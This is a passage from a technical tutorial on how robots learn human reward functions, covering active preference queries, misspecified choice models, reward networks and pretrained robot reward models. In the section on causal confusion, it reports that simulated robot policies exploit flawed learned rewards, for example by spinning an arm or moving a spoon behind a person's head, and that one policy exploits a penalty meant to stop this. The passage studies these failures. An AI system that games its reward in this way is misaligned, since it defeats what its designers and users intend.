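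However, p can be 0.5 either because the robot is unsure which kind of person it is dealing with or because the person has no preference. Bıyık and colleagues proved in 2019 that showing the same motion twice achieves the best possible score under volume removal, although the answer teaches the robot nothing. They also gave the example of a robot that wants to know how fast to move, from 0 to 10 metres per second, and asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. Volume removal usually does better than this in practice, but that is little reason to trust it, because the improvement comes from the numerical search getting stuck at other pairs before it finds the useless ones.

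Their replacement was information gain, the expected reduction in the robot's uncertainty about the weights. Uncertainty here means entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is measured in bits. The gain from a query Q can be written as

Gain(Q) = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

The first term measures how unsure the robot is about the answer. The second measures how unsure the person would be, averaged over the weights they might have. A good question therefore has an answer that the robot can't predict but the person finds easy. With M samples of w from the posterior, the robot estimates the gain as

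(1/M) Σ_q Σ_w P(q | w) log₂ [ M × P(q | w) / Σ_w′ P(q | w′) ]

where q runs over the possible answers. This takes about as much computation as volume removal.

The three-candidate example shows how much the two rules can differ. The table lists scores for four possible second questions, calculated from the posterior after the first answer.

| Second question | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) |
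|---|---|---|
| The same motion twice | 0.50 | 0 |
| (0.2, 1.0) or (0.6, 0.2) | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| (0.2, 0.2) or (0.2, 0.8), as asked above | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| The first question again | 0.35 | 0.26 |

The question the robot asked was a poor one because a person with A's weights, the most likely candidate at that point, would have been equally likely to pick either motion. The pair in the second row separates A from C much better, since a person with A's weights would pick the first motion 88% of the time and a person with C's would pick the second 80% of the time. The robot would have learned more even by repeating the first question, provided the person considered it afresh.

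Both rules are greedy, meaning they pick the best next question without planning later ones. The 2019 paper claimed that greedy information gain is provably close to the best possible sequence of questions. Bıyık and colleagues withdrew this claim in 2020 because the proof needs a mathematical property that information gain lacks when later questions depend on earlier answers. The case for information gain therefore rests on experiments. Volume removal does have a similar guarantee of near-optimality, but only for the amount of unscaled probability removed, which the identical-motions result shows can have little to do with learning.

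The robot can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking questions. If each question carries a penalty, such as for the person's time, measured in the same units as information gain, the robot should stop once every available question's penalty exceeds its expected information gain. Bıyık and colleagues proved this rule optimal, but their proof compares only fixed lists of further questions, not plans that adapt to the answers.

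### How many answers it takes when the features are right

In this section's experiments, the reward was a weighted sum of the listed features, or the researchers assumed it was. The counts are therefore closer to a best case than to what a designer should expect in a real kitchen.

In a simulated driving task, Sadigh and colleagues' method approached the right reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions actively or did not generate new motions for them. Bıyık and Sadigh then had ten people answer 150 queries for a driving task and for a robot that tosses a ball at baskets, each with four features. With the car's speed fixed, about 70 answers were enough for safe and sensible driving. The tossing preferences settled reasonably well after about 100. Most drivers ended up with very similar weights, but the posterior stayed wider for two who had different views on collisions.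 One preferred hitting another car to leaving the road, and the other regarded some collisions as near misses.

They also wanted to shorten the wait between questions. Optimising each question separately took between 79 and 189 seconds, depending on the task, while their method prepared ten questions at once and took 4 to 6 seconds per question. The comparison slightly favours the batch method, because it drew its candidate motions in advance. Picking the ten highest-scoring pairs would give ten nearly identical questions, so the method starts with the best 200, repeatedly finds the two most similar, and drops the less informative one until ten remain. The robot can't use the answers within a batch to choose the other questions in it, so it may need more answers in total. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) kept the batches but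 replaced volume removal with information gain.

In the 2019 experiments, Bıyık and colleagues first tested that replacement on 100 simulated users with random weights in each of four tasks. Learning was faster with information gain than with volume removal in all four, with or without the "about equal" answer. They then recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a real Fetch robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by each method, in random order and without knowing which was which. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings (p < 0.005), and in the two simulations they also preferred the behaviour learned from them (p < 0.05). Before answering, participants ranked the features, described in plain language, to help them answer consistently. This ranking is reasonable for comparing two ways of choosing questions, but it also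 means that everyone began by thinking in terms of the robot's features.

Demonstrations can replace many queries. In 2020 Bıyık and colleagues gave simulated robots one demonstration followed by ten queries. Without the demonstration, matching that result took 30 queries in driving, 35 in landing a spacecraft and 20 in reaching with an arm. These queries were chosen by volume removal, and choosing them by information gain might narrow the gap. But three demonstrations did worse than one in the arm task, where good demonstrations are hard to produce and poor ones concentrated the posterior in the wrong place.

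A study with 15 people and the real arm compared five demonstrations with one demonstration plus 15 queries. People preferred the robot trained with queries and judged it better at the task. The robot trained only on demonstrations had often learned to avoid the obstacle so strongly that it didn't reach for the goal at all when the obstacle was closer. But many people struggled to give demonstrations through a keyboard, so the bad teaching interface partly explains the result. Participants did not find the query system significantly easier to use, and several complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for each question.

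Bıyık and colleagues also proved that if a robot will receive both kinds of feedback, it should take the demonstrations first, because it can then ask about what they left unclear. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* finds that demonstrations are more informative than comparisons when people are reliable, and less informative when they are not. An unreliable demonstrator choosing among thousands of motions will often pick one that reveals little, whereas a comparison query can limit the choice to two motions that differ in an informative way. This happens even when the person is equally reliable at both tasks. A robot that assumes the wrong β may therefore request the less informative kind of feedback and then misinterpret it.

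### When the choice model is wrong

The likelihood is accurate only if the choice model is, and reward networks usually rely on the same model. Even when the model is correct, a single mistaken answer can change the robot's beliefs a lot. Suppose a person with A's weights answers the first question in the example wrongly, which should happen about once in 21 tries at β = 5, and then answers it correctly when the robot asks again. The two answers don't cancel out. Under C, both answers are equally likely, so getting one of each is much more probable than under A. The robot therefore gives C a probability of 0.73 and A only 0.13. If the robot had assumed β = 1, the three candidates would have remained almost equally probable.

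This is part of a general pattern. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* proves that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of their true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person never errs, the true reward has the highest likelihood whatever β the robot assumes. Underestimating β is therefore less harmful than overestimating it. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) argues more broadly that active Bayesian methods like those above are highly vulnerable to false answers because they aren't designed to handle any.

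People also err in systematic ways. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* simulates people who undervalue later rewards, people who attend only to the most intense moments, and people who overestimate their chances of a good outcome. The researchers kept the Boltzmann formula but fitted β on tasks where they knew the reward. Fitting β improved the inferred reward for the first two biases but not for the third. When the simulated people were strongly optimistic, the formula could not reproduce their behaviour under any reward. When they ignored almost all later rewards, the formula could match their behaviour well, but many different rewards matched it about equally well, so a close fit did not guarantee that the inferred reward was correct.

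Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how much a small error in the assumed model of a person can distort the inferred reward. They analysed the maximum-likelihood reward, not a full posterior. Their first theorem applies to any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of demonstrations. It shows that there is a person whose behaviour differs from the model by as little as you like, in every state and for every reward, and whose likeliest actions are exactly those in the demonstrations, yet the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two rewards under consideration.

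The construction imagines a person who follows the model everywhere except in narrow bands around the recorded actions, where their probability density is enormously higher under one particular reward. The bands are so narrow that they hardly affect the overall difference between the person and the model, but the inference uses only the recorded actions, which all fall inside them. The theorem rules out a universal guarantee, but it doesn't show that such failures are likely, because real people don't have quirks at precisely the joint angles that a robot happened to record.

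Hong and colleagues then proved a milder result under an extra assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that as a reward parameter moves steadily in one direction, an action that has started to become less likely can't become more likely again, and the likelihood must curve by at least some amount c. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most 2/c times the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person and the model. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

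The strength of this guarantee depends on c. For a single Boltzmann choice among motions with a linear reward, the curvature for each weight is β² times the variance of its feature among the options. If all the motions have the same height, the curvature for the height weight is zero and the bound is vacuous. So the guarantee is weakest for the weights the feedback is least informative about, which are also the ones for which a designer would most want it.

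The experimental results are consistent with the milder theorem. In three small grid worlds, simulated people either underestimated how often they would slip or undervalued later rewards. In a spacecraft-landing game, they misjudged the engine's power or were still learning to play. The error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the model of the person. Hong and colleagues also collected landings from ten real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a program to imitate these players. As they moved the assumed model step by step from near-perfect play towards the imitation, the inferred reward improved. These results are encouraging, but each experiment had only one unknown number to infer, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad. With several correlated features, an error in the model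 could shift credit from one weight to another, which these experiments couldn't test.

### Misjudging what the person could have chosen

The Boltzmann formula also needs the right set of options, meaning those the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs will infer a preference for flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

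The experiment tested this kind of error in four simulated grids containing patches of lava. A simulated person gave the best demonstration available to them, and the robot interpreted it as a choice from a different set of options. Regret is the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options, so a negative number means the mistake happened to help. Each row of the table averages 24 runs.

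| The robot's assumed options | Could the person choose the best option in either set? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Some real options missing | Yes | 0.04 |
| Some false options added | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing and some added | Yes | −0.001 |
| Some false options added | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing and some added | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes made no difference to what the robot did. The large average in the last row comes from a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7. In such cases the person has only bad options and picks the least bad, but the robot's assumed set omits the worse options and includes better ones that weren't available. One simulated person demonstrated a long path through lava because their only alternative crossed slightly more of it. The demonstrated path was the longest in the robot's assumed set and crossed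 the most lava, so the robot concluded that the person wanted long paths and lava, when they wanted to avoid both.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options, since that makes the case in the last row less likely. This reduces the worst errors but leaves others. The shopper's robot already assumed too many options, and so did the robot in their most realistic test. In that test, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, because that is what "goal" ordinarily means. The robot also considered a path that avoided the lava and never reached the goal, and it treated the person's not choosing that path as evidence of what they wanted. The regret was 0.67, nearly three times the average for that test's row.

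Even a preference query, where the robot shows the person both options, can go wrong in this way if the person overlooks something, as the shopper did.

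## Training a flexible reward model

A flexible reward model has thousands to billions of parameters, and most programs search for a single setting of them that makes the person's feedback probable under the Boltzmann choice model. They start from arbitrary parameters, then repeatedly measure how badly the network predicts the feedback and adjust every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error.

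### Learning from comparisons

Let R_θ(ξ) be the network's score for a motion ξ, where θ stands for all its parameters. The network usually scores each time step, and the motion's score is the sum. The loss, meaning the error that training reduces, is

L(θ) = −Σ log σ(R_θ(preferred) − R_θ(rejected)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

and the sum runs over all the comparisons. Each term is the cross-entropy for one comparison, the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability of the answer the person gave. There is no β because the network can make its scores as large or as small as it needs.

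Suppose an untrained network gives the cup's direct motion a score of 1.5 and the detour 0.5, and the person picks the detour. The network gave that answer a probability of 0.27, so the loss is 1.31. Training raises the detour's score and lowers the direct motion's score, each with a strength of 1 − 0.27 = 0.73. Once the detour leads by 3 points, the probability is 0.95 and the strength has fallen to 0.05. Each answer gives information only about the difference between two total scores, so training takes many answers to identify which time steps made one motion better.

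The robot also needs a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state. It usually gets one through reinforcement learning, in which it tries out actions and gradually favours those that lead to higher scores. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, combined the two kinds of learning in a loop:

1. The robot acts with its current policy and records short clips.
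2. A person compares pairs of clips.
3. The program fits the reward network to all the answers so far.
4. Reinforcement learning improves the policy against the network's scores, and the loop returns to step 1.

An improved policy produces new kinds of motion, and going back to step 1 lets the person correct the network's scores for those motions. However, *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that the user must stay involved throughout training, and that the robot's early attempts may be unsafe for people and hardware. The alternative is to collect all the comparisons in advance and go through the remaining steps once.

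The amount of feedback varies widely. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) used between 780 and 52,326 simulated comparisons per task. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) used at most 256 on simple simulated problems. On the hardest of these, landing a spacecraft, a policy trained on 256 comparisons alone scored 47.5, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores about 100. By contrast, in Bıyık and Sadigh's experiments, where the features were supplied in advance, about 70 to 100 answers were enough to estimate four weights.

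### Learning from demonstrations

For demonstrations, the standard procedure is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Wulfmeier and colleagues extended to networks. It uses the Boltzmann formula for whole motions. With the network's score in place of β w·Φ(ξ), the logarithm of the probability of a demonstration ξ_D is

log P(ξ_D) = R_θ(ξ_D) − log Σ exp(R_θ(ξ′)), summing over every possible motion ξ′

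Its gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the parameters, is

∇ log P(ξ_D) = ∇R_θ(ξ_D) − Σ P_θ(ξ′) ∇R_θ(ξ′)

The first term raises the score of the demonstrated motion. The second lowers the score of every motion in proportion to the probability the network currently assigns it. If only four motions are possible and the network starts with equal scores, each has a probability of 0.25. The demonstrated motion then gets a net upward push of 0.75, and each of the others gets a downward push of 0.25. When the demonstrated motion's probability reaches 0.9, its upward push is only 0.1.

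If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the gradient is the demonstration's features minus the average features the current reward predicts. Training stops when they match, which is also the aim of Abbeel and Ng's method. A neural network has no fixed list of features to match, so training has to use the same gradient to learn the features as well as their weights.

For a real arm, programs estimate the second term from a sample of motions. *Guided Cost Learning* samples from a policy that it keeps training on the current reward, so the sample shifts towards motions the network scores highly. This matters because training directly lowers the scores only of motions in the sample. If the network gives a high score to an odd motion that never appears there, nothing corrects the score, and a policy trained later may learn to produce that motion.

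### How a network can fit the data and still be wrong

Tien and colleagues studied a simulated robot that feeds a person with a spoon. In nearly all the training motions, the spoon stays in front of the person's face. Let d be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, negative if the spoon is behind it. Two simple rewards then give the same scores on almost all the data:

| Spoon position | Correct reward, −\|d\| | Wrong reward, −d |
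|---|---|---|
| 20 cm in front | −20 | −20 |
| 5 cm in front | −5 | −5 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind | −20 | +20 |

A network can learn either reward, and comparisons in which the spoon is always in front of the face don't distinguish between them. The network in this study learned something close to the wrong reward, and the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. This is causal confusion, in which a learner relies on a property that accompanied the one that mattered. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls it reward confusion when it happens in a learned reward.

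For each task, Tien and colleagues began with a known reward and a policy trained on it. They made this policy act randomly between 0% and 100% of the time to produce motions of varying quality, then used the known reward to label the better motion in every pair. Their largest training set had 52,326 comparisons, but these came from only 324 motions, so it was less varied than a set of that size could be. The reward network had two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units. They tested it on 1,770 comparisons among 60 other motions, then trained a policy on the learned reward for a million steps. The table gives averages over three runs.

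| Task | Test comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching for a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reaching arm folded up and spun very fast. Joint speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the policy exploited that correlation to an extreme by spinning. Reinforcement learning had successfully optimized the learned reward in all three tasks, since that reward rated the bad policies above the good ones. In the feeding task, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277 under that reward, while the policy trained on the true reward scored 124.

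Accuracy on test comparisons did not reveal the problem because the test motions came from the same source as the training motions, and hardly any of them involved spinning arms or spoons behind heads. But optimizing the policy for high scores moves it away from these familiar motions. The title of a 2025 paper by Fluri, Lang and colleagues, which *CriticHack* (2026) cites, states the general problem: "Low training error does not guarantee low regret."

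Tien and colleagues looked for what makes the fault worse:

- **Irrelevant inputs.** Removing joint angles and speeds from the network's input greatly improved reaching. It didn't help with feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the network needs.
- **Noisy answers.** A simulated person who followed the Boltzmann model with β = 1 mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs. Test accuracy stayed high, but the policies became much worse.
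- **Missing inputs.** In a separate comparison on the feeding task, success was 97.3% when the network could see what happened to the food and 4.0% when it couldn't. In the second case the robot brought the spoon to the mouth and spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without seeing the food, so only the reward network needed that information.
- **Network size.** A larger network came closer to the true reward on the training motions but was further from it on the motions its policy produced.

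The itch-scratching task shows that the right inputs may not be enough. The network had every measurement that the true reward used, yet more data, a larger network and error-free answers all failed to produce a policy that could scratch. Performance improved much more when the researchers added a ready-made input indicating whether a scratch had just occurred.

Two remedies also failed. When the policy was penalised for straying from the training motions, it learned to exploit the penalty too. The second remedy was a version of Christiano and colleagues' loop that added ten new motions from the latest policy in each of 50 rounds. Test error stayed very low, but the policies remained poor. Tien and colleagues call this test preliminary, so it is weak evidence against the loop in general.

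More data helped in one task, feeding, where success rose from 5.7% with 780 comparisons to 43.7% with 7,140 and 60.3% with 52,326. Success at scratching never got above 1.3%. The researchers picked these tasks because they show the fault, so the figures are weak evidence of how common it is. In a running task where the true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed, the networks trained on the two larger sets ranked the policies more or less correctly.

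### Reward models pretrained on many robots

A wider range of training motions leaves fewer coincidences for a network to learn. Since 2025, several groups have trained reward models on videos of many robots and tasks, so that a robot can start a new task with a reward model that already partly works. Most of these models estimate the robot's progress on a task from a video and a written instruction. Many build on a vision-language model, a large network already trained on images and text from the internet.

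Progress labels are easy to make. In a successful demonstration with T frames, the program labels frame t with t/T. In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small network this way on about five demonstrations for each of 15 to 20 tasks, plus about 356,000 motions from an existing collection. Successful demonstrations never show lost progress, so they also rewound videos. If a robot grasps a cup and the last few frames then play backwards, it appears to drop the cup, and the labels fall. They also trained the network to give zero progress when the video and the instruction didn't match.

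These labels can lead to a new form of causal confusion, because a network can predict t/T by counting frames. Zhang, Luo and colleagues therefore gave the network the position of the first frame only. In simulation, they tested their reward on 17 unseen tasks that looked like the training tasks but needed different motions. Robots trained with it did about twice as well on new tasks as those trained with competing methods. On a real two-armed robot, it improved pretrained policies about fivefold, though a person still had to indicate when the robot had succeeded.

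In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained models to score a robot's finished attempt at a task from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). Public robot data consist mostly of successes, so the researchers created failures by changing the instruction paired with a video. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failed attempt when the instruction is changed to cleaning the pot. They also cut successful videos short. This gave 45,072 training examples. They tested 22 models on 2,831 other examples, with human-checked labels and instructions that did not appear in training.

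Their best model had an average error of 0.665 points on the five-point scale. The best general-purpose model, GPT-5 mini, had an error of 0.691, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google had trained for robotics, had 0.906. Both of those models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Their model's accuracy was uneven, with an error of 1.394 on one two-armed robot. Adding the artificial failures reduced the error of a smaller version of the model from 1.450 to 0.845.

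They then used the scores to train a real arm on two tasks that were not in the model's training data. Each figure is the success rate over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Placing a toy monkey on a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person judging each attempt | 75% | 90% |

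The improvement over the starting policy is clear, but 20 trials are too few to show how far the model still falls short of a person. On the drawer task, there were 16 successes for the model and 18 for the person.

Lee and colleagues also found, in three simulated tasks, that reward models with higher test accuracy produced better policies (r = 0.83). Two differences probably explain the apparent conflict with Tien and colleagues' findings. Lee and colleagues compared models at very different stages of training, whereas all the networks in Tien and colleagues' main results were already accurate. Lee and colleagues also started from a policy trained on demonstrations, so the robot was less likely to behave in ways that were missing from the reward model's training data. Test accuracy is therefore useful for ruling out bad reward models, but much less useful for confirming that a model is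 good.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model on more than a million motions from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. It is hard to say how much progress each frame of a failed attempt represents, so the model also learns by comparing two videos and predicting which better completes the instruction. The program makes these pairs automatically by pairing a success with a failure, a matching instruction with a mismatched one, or a normal video with a rewound one. Both videos have eight frames, so the model can't use length as a clue.

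They tested the model on 976 new videos from three institutions. In successful videos, its scores had a correlation of 0.94 with time, against 0.88 for RoboReward. It was less reliable at ranking failed, partly successful and successful attempts, where its Kendall coefficient was 0.64, against 0.50 for the better of the two RoboReward models. This coefficient is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so 0.64 means that about 82% of pairs were in the right order if there were no ties.

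The Kendall coefficient, which measures ranking, is a better guide than the correlation to whether a reward model will help a policy in training, because such a policy fails most of the time. A version of Robometer trained only on progress labels reached a correlation of 0.93 but a Kendall coefficient of 0.31. Adding comparisons raised the Kendall coefficient to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64, while the correlation hardly changed. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), likewise warns that tests using only smooth, successful demonstrations can't distinguish real progress from elapsed time.

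On a real robot arm, Robometer's rewards raised success at a one-stage task from 20% to 85%, while success with RoboReward's reached 55%. RoboReward often gave the maximum reward for picking up the wrong object. But Robometer can't detect contact forces or grip firmness, may miss rare kinds of failure, and was not trained to recognise dangerous states.

Vision-language reward models can also give the same motion contradictory rewards when someone rephrases the instruction, a problem that *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) investigates. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) uses a few demonstrations to find an instruction that makes the model judge success more accurately, then keeps that instruction while the robot learns. Without such tuning, a vision-language model could report success as soon as the robot picked up an object, before placing it.

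### Task progress and one person's preferences

These models would not protect the laptop by themselves. If the instruction is to take the cup across the table, both the direct motion and the detour complete the task, and the final frame of a demonstration of either one is labeled 1. Robometer is trained on comparisons of which video better completes the instruction, and these contain no information about one person's taste. The user could add "keep away from the laptop" to the instruction, but would have to think of it first, and the model would have to respond sensibly to the wording.

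Fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a pretrained model on new data, can adapt it to a new setting. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Robometer on a collection of robot failures and corrections, and its Kendall coefficient on that collection rose from 0.44 to 0.80. The vision-language model that Robometer started from reached only 0.10 after the same fine-tuning, so the robot pretraining was valuable. But the collection held about 11,000 motions, far more than one user will supply, and it was still about success at tasks.

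Pooling feedback from many users provides more data but can erase the differences between them. If half the users prefer the detour and half the direct motion, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the two motions have equal scores. If 80% prefer the detour, the loss is lowest when the detour scores log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 points, higher, and a robot that maximises the score takes the detour for everyone. The same problem arises with language models. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that the best reward model it tested correctly predicted individual users' preferences less than 76% of the time in every domain.

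Kim and colleagues propose a compromise in which similar users share a reward. Their method first trains a network on all users' unlabeled motions to predict how the state will change at the next step. It then freezes this network and uses it as a shared description of motion, on which it trains a small number of reward networks from users' "good" and "bad" labels. It alternates between assigning each user to the reward that best explains their labels and refitting each reward, mostly to its own users. Finally, it derives one policy from each reward. The designer chooses the number of groups and therefore the number of policies. This matters for products such as powered exoskeletons, where regulators require evidence that the software is safe, because a separate policy for every user would be hard to validate.

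With few and noisy labels per user, this did better in simulated walking and running tasks than one shared policy or a separate policy for each user. However, a user whose preferences fit none of the groups still gets the nearest group's policy.

Even with learned networks, a user's preferences can be represented by a short list of unknown numbers. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) trained networks across many versions of a task, each described by a vector ω. In their driving simulation, ω represented preferences about lanes, speed, acceleration and following distance. The networks estimate how valuable each action is for any given ω. With a new user, the robot keeps the networks fixed and maintains a posterior over ω, which it updates with the Boltzmann formula whenever the user chooses between two actions. It asks the user to choose only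 when it expects the answer to improve its behaviour by more than a set threshold.

In simulation, this method got better results with fewer questions than two simpler ways of deciding when to ask, and people in a driving study also preferred it. It needs little input from each user because the networks have already learned how preferences can vary. Relying on that training also limits the method in the same way as a feature set. If none of the training versions involved a driver who cares about staying away from lorries, there may be no value of ω that describes that driver.

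### Networks that output a distribution

Myers and colleagues get a posterior by limiting it to ω. Variational inference instead approximates a posterior over the reward itself, by training a network to find the member of a simple family of distributions that is closest to the true posterior. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applied this method to demonstrations in 2021, and Baur and colleagues extended it to four types of feedback.

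Their network takes a state s and an action a and outputs a mean μ(s, a) and a variance σ²(s, a), which define a Gaussian distribution over the reward for that step. Training maximises

Σ (average log-probability of each type of feedback) − λ₁ × KL(q, prior) + λ₂ × (agreement with action values)

For the first term, the program draws rewards from the network's distribution, q, and checks how well they explain the feedback. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of q from the prior, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. This term stops the network from becoming confident without evidence. The third uses another network to estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward after taking action a in state s. The reward for a step should equal Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′), the value of this action minus the discounted value of the next. Because the program learns Q alongside the reward, it doesn't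 have to solve a planning problem for every candidate reward.

Each type of feedback needs only its own likelihood. Comparisons and demonstrations use the Boltzmann formulas given earlier. For ratings, the model learns cut-off points that divide the range of rewards into grades. For stops, the probability that the person intervenes at the current step is 1 − exp(−λ × accumulated loss). The accumulated loss is the total amount by which the robot's actions so far were worse than the best ones available. With λ = 1 and an accumulated loss of 0.5, the probability of a stop is 39%.

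In three small grid worlds, the method received 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stops and one demonstration. Policies trained on the combined result scored between 95 and 100 on the same scale as before. Training took about 5 seconds, compared with about 155 seconds for a sampling method that performed no better. Combining types of feedback didn't always help, though. In the spacecraft task, 32 demonstrations alone scored 115.7, and adding 256 each of comparisons, ratings and stops lowered the score to 93.5. With the total amount of feedback held fixed in the grid worlds, one informative type often beat a mixture of all four.

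The variance does reflect some of the uncertainty that remains after feedback. After a demonstration in a grid world, it was low along the demonstrated path, while large areas elsewhere stayed uncertain. But the variance omits several other sources of uncertainty.

The program draws separate random noise for each step's reward, so it leaves out any correlation between errors at different steps. Suppose the robot doesn't know whether the user minds the cup being near the laptop, and this adds an uncertainty of 0.1 to the reward at each of 50 steps. The errors all go in the same direction because they come from a single unknown fact, so the uncertainty about the total is 50 × 0.1 = 5. With independent noise, the errors mostly cancel, and the total's uncertainty is only √50 × 0.1, or about 0.7. A posterior over the laptop weight would give the right answer, because the same weight applies to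 every step.

Another limitation is that the method still learns a single setting of the network's parameters. The prior term applies only to the states and actions in the training data, so nothing forces the variance to rise in unfamiliar states. Those are the states where Tien and colleagues' policies went wrong, and a robot that relies on the variance to plan cautiously could be overconfident there.

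The variance also depends on the assumed choice model. Baur and colleagues tested this by making simulated people less reliable than the model assumed. With all four types of feedback, the method kept at least 90% of its performance in two grid worlds when only the comparisons, only the ratings or only the stops were faulty. When only the demonstrations were faulty, it kept 38% in one and 50% in the other. The method could treat the noise settings as unknowns with their own priors, but these experiments fixed them in advance. All the feedback was simulated, so the experiments don't show how well the variance would track the mistakes of real people.

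## How the two approaches perform with complete and incomplete features

Whether a short list of feature weights beats a trained network depends on how the person's preferences relate to the features. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), which tests features that a robot has learned from people, describes a set of features as complete if a network that takes them as input can predict the person's choices, and simple if a weighted sum of them can.

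The person served by the coffee-carrying robot could have one of three kinds of preference. If they care only about effort, height and laptop intrusion, and trade them off at fixed rates, the features are complete and a weighted sum combines them correctly. If they want the cup at a medium height, high enough to clear the clutter but low enough to limit the mess from a spill, the features are still complete, but a weighted sum combines them wrongly because no weight on height can make the middle best. If they care about keeping the coffee away from their lap, the features are incomplete, and no function of the three can express that preference.

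A network can at best match structured inference in the first case, but can outperform it in the other two if the network has enough feedback and the right inputs.

### A rough calculation of when a network overtakes

The error in a learned reward has two parts. Bias is the error that would remain even with unlimited feedback, because the model can't express the person's reward. Variance is the error that comes from having only a limited sample of feedback. For ordinary least-squares fitting, the variance is roughly σ²p/n, where p is the number of quantities the model has to estimate, n is the number of pieces of feedback and σ² measures how noisy each piece is. If the weighted sum has k weights and the flexible model has no bias, then

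error of the weighted sum ≈ b² + σ²k/n

error of the flexible model ≈ σ²p/n

b² is the share of the variation in the person's reward that the best weighted sum does not explain. The two errors are equal when n = σ²(p − k)/b².

The table is a rough illustration with invented numbers. It assumes three weights and σ² = 1, meaning the noise in each piece of feedback is as large as the variation in reward between motions.

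| Share of the variation that the weighted sum misses | Feedback needed by a flexible model with 20 unknowns | Feedback needed by a network with 500 unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | never overtakes | never overtakes |
| 1% | 1,700 | 49,700 |
| 5% | 340 | 9,940 |
| 25% | 68 | 1,988 |

For a person who answers 100 questions, a weighted sum that misses a quarter of what they care about would work better than the network, but the model with 20 unknowns would beat both. So a designer who distrusts the weighted sum doesn't have to use a large network instead.

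These numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. A network usually has far fewer effective unknowns than parameters, because regularisation and pretraining rule out many parameter settings. The formula also assumes direct readings of the reward, but an answer to a preference query carries less information than that, which shifts the error in the opposite direction.

### Why the calculation fails in new situations

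The formula averages the error over the kinds of motion and scene in which the person taught the robot. The error can be completely different for other kinds of motion or scene.

A person might care only about how close the cup comes to their body, while the robot measures only how close it comes to the laptop. If the person sits just behind the laptop during teaching, the two measurements might have a correlation of 0.95. The best laptop weight would then miss only about 10% of the variation in the person's reward. By the formula above, the 500-unknown network would need about 5,100 pieces of feedback to outperform that weight.

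When the person moves to the other side of the table, the correlation becomes −0.95. If the robot keeps the same laptop weight, its squared error is 3.7 times the variation in reward. Treating every motion as equally good would give a smaller error, equal to that variation. More feedback from the person's old seat would not have prevented the larger error.

A model that includes both measurements also gets worse when the person moves, because it learned from data in which the two were nearly identical. For a weighted sum of the two, the variance is about 20 times as large in the new seating as in the old. But that error keeps shrinking as the person gives more feedback from the old seat. If the correlation had been perfect, no amount of feedback would have separated the two measurements, and a network could have relied on the wrong one, as in the causal confusion that Tien and colleagues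 found.

### Gaussian processes against weighted sums

In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) tested a model that is more flexible than a weighted sum but needs less data than a typical network. Their prior over the person's reward was a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. They kept a short list of features and a posterior but dropped the assumption that the reward is a weighted sum.

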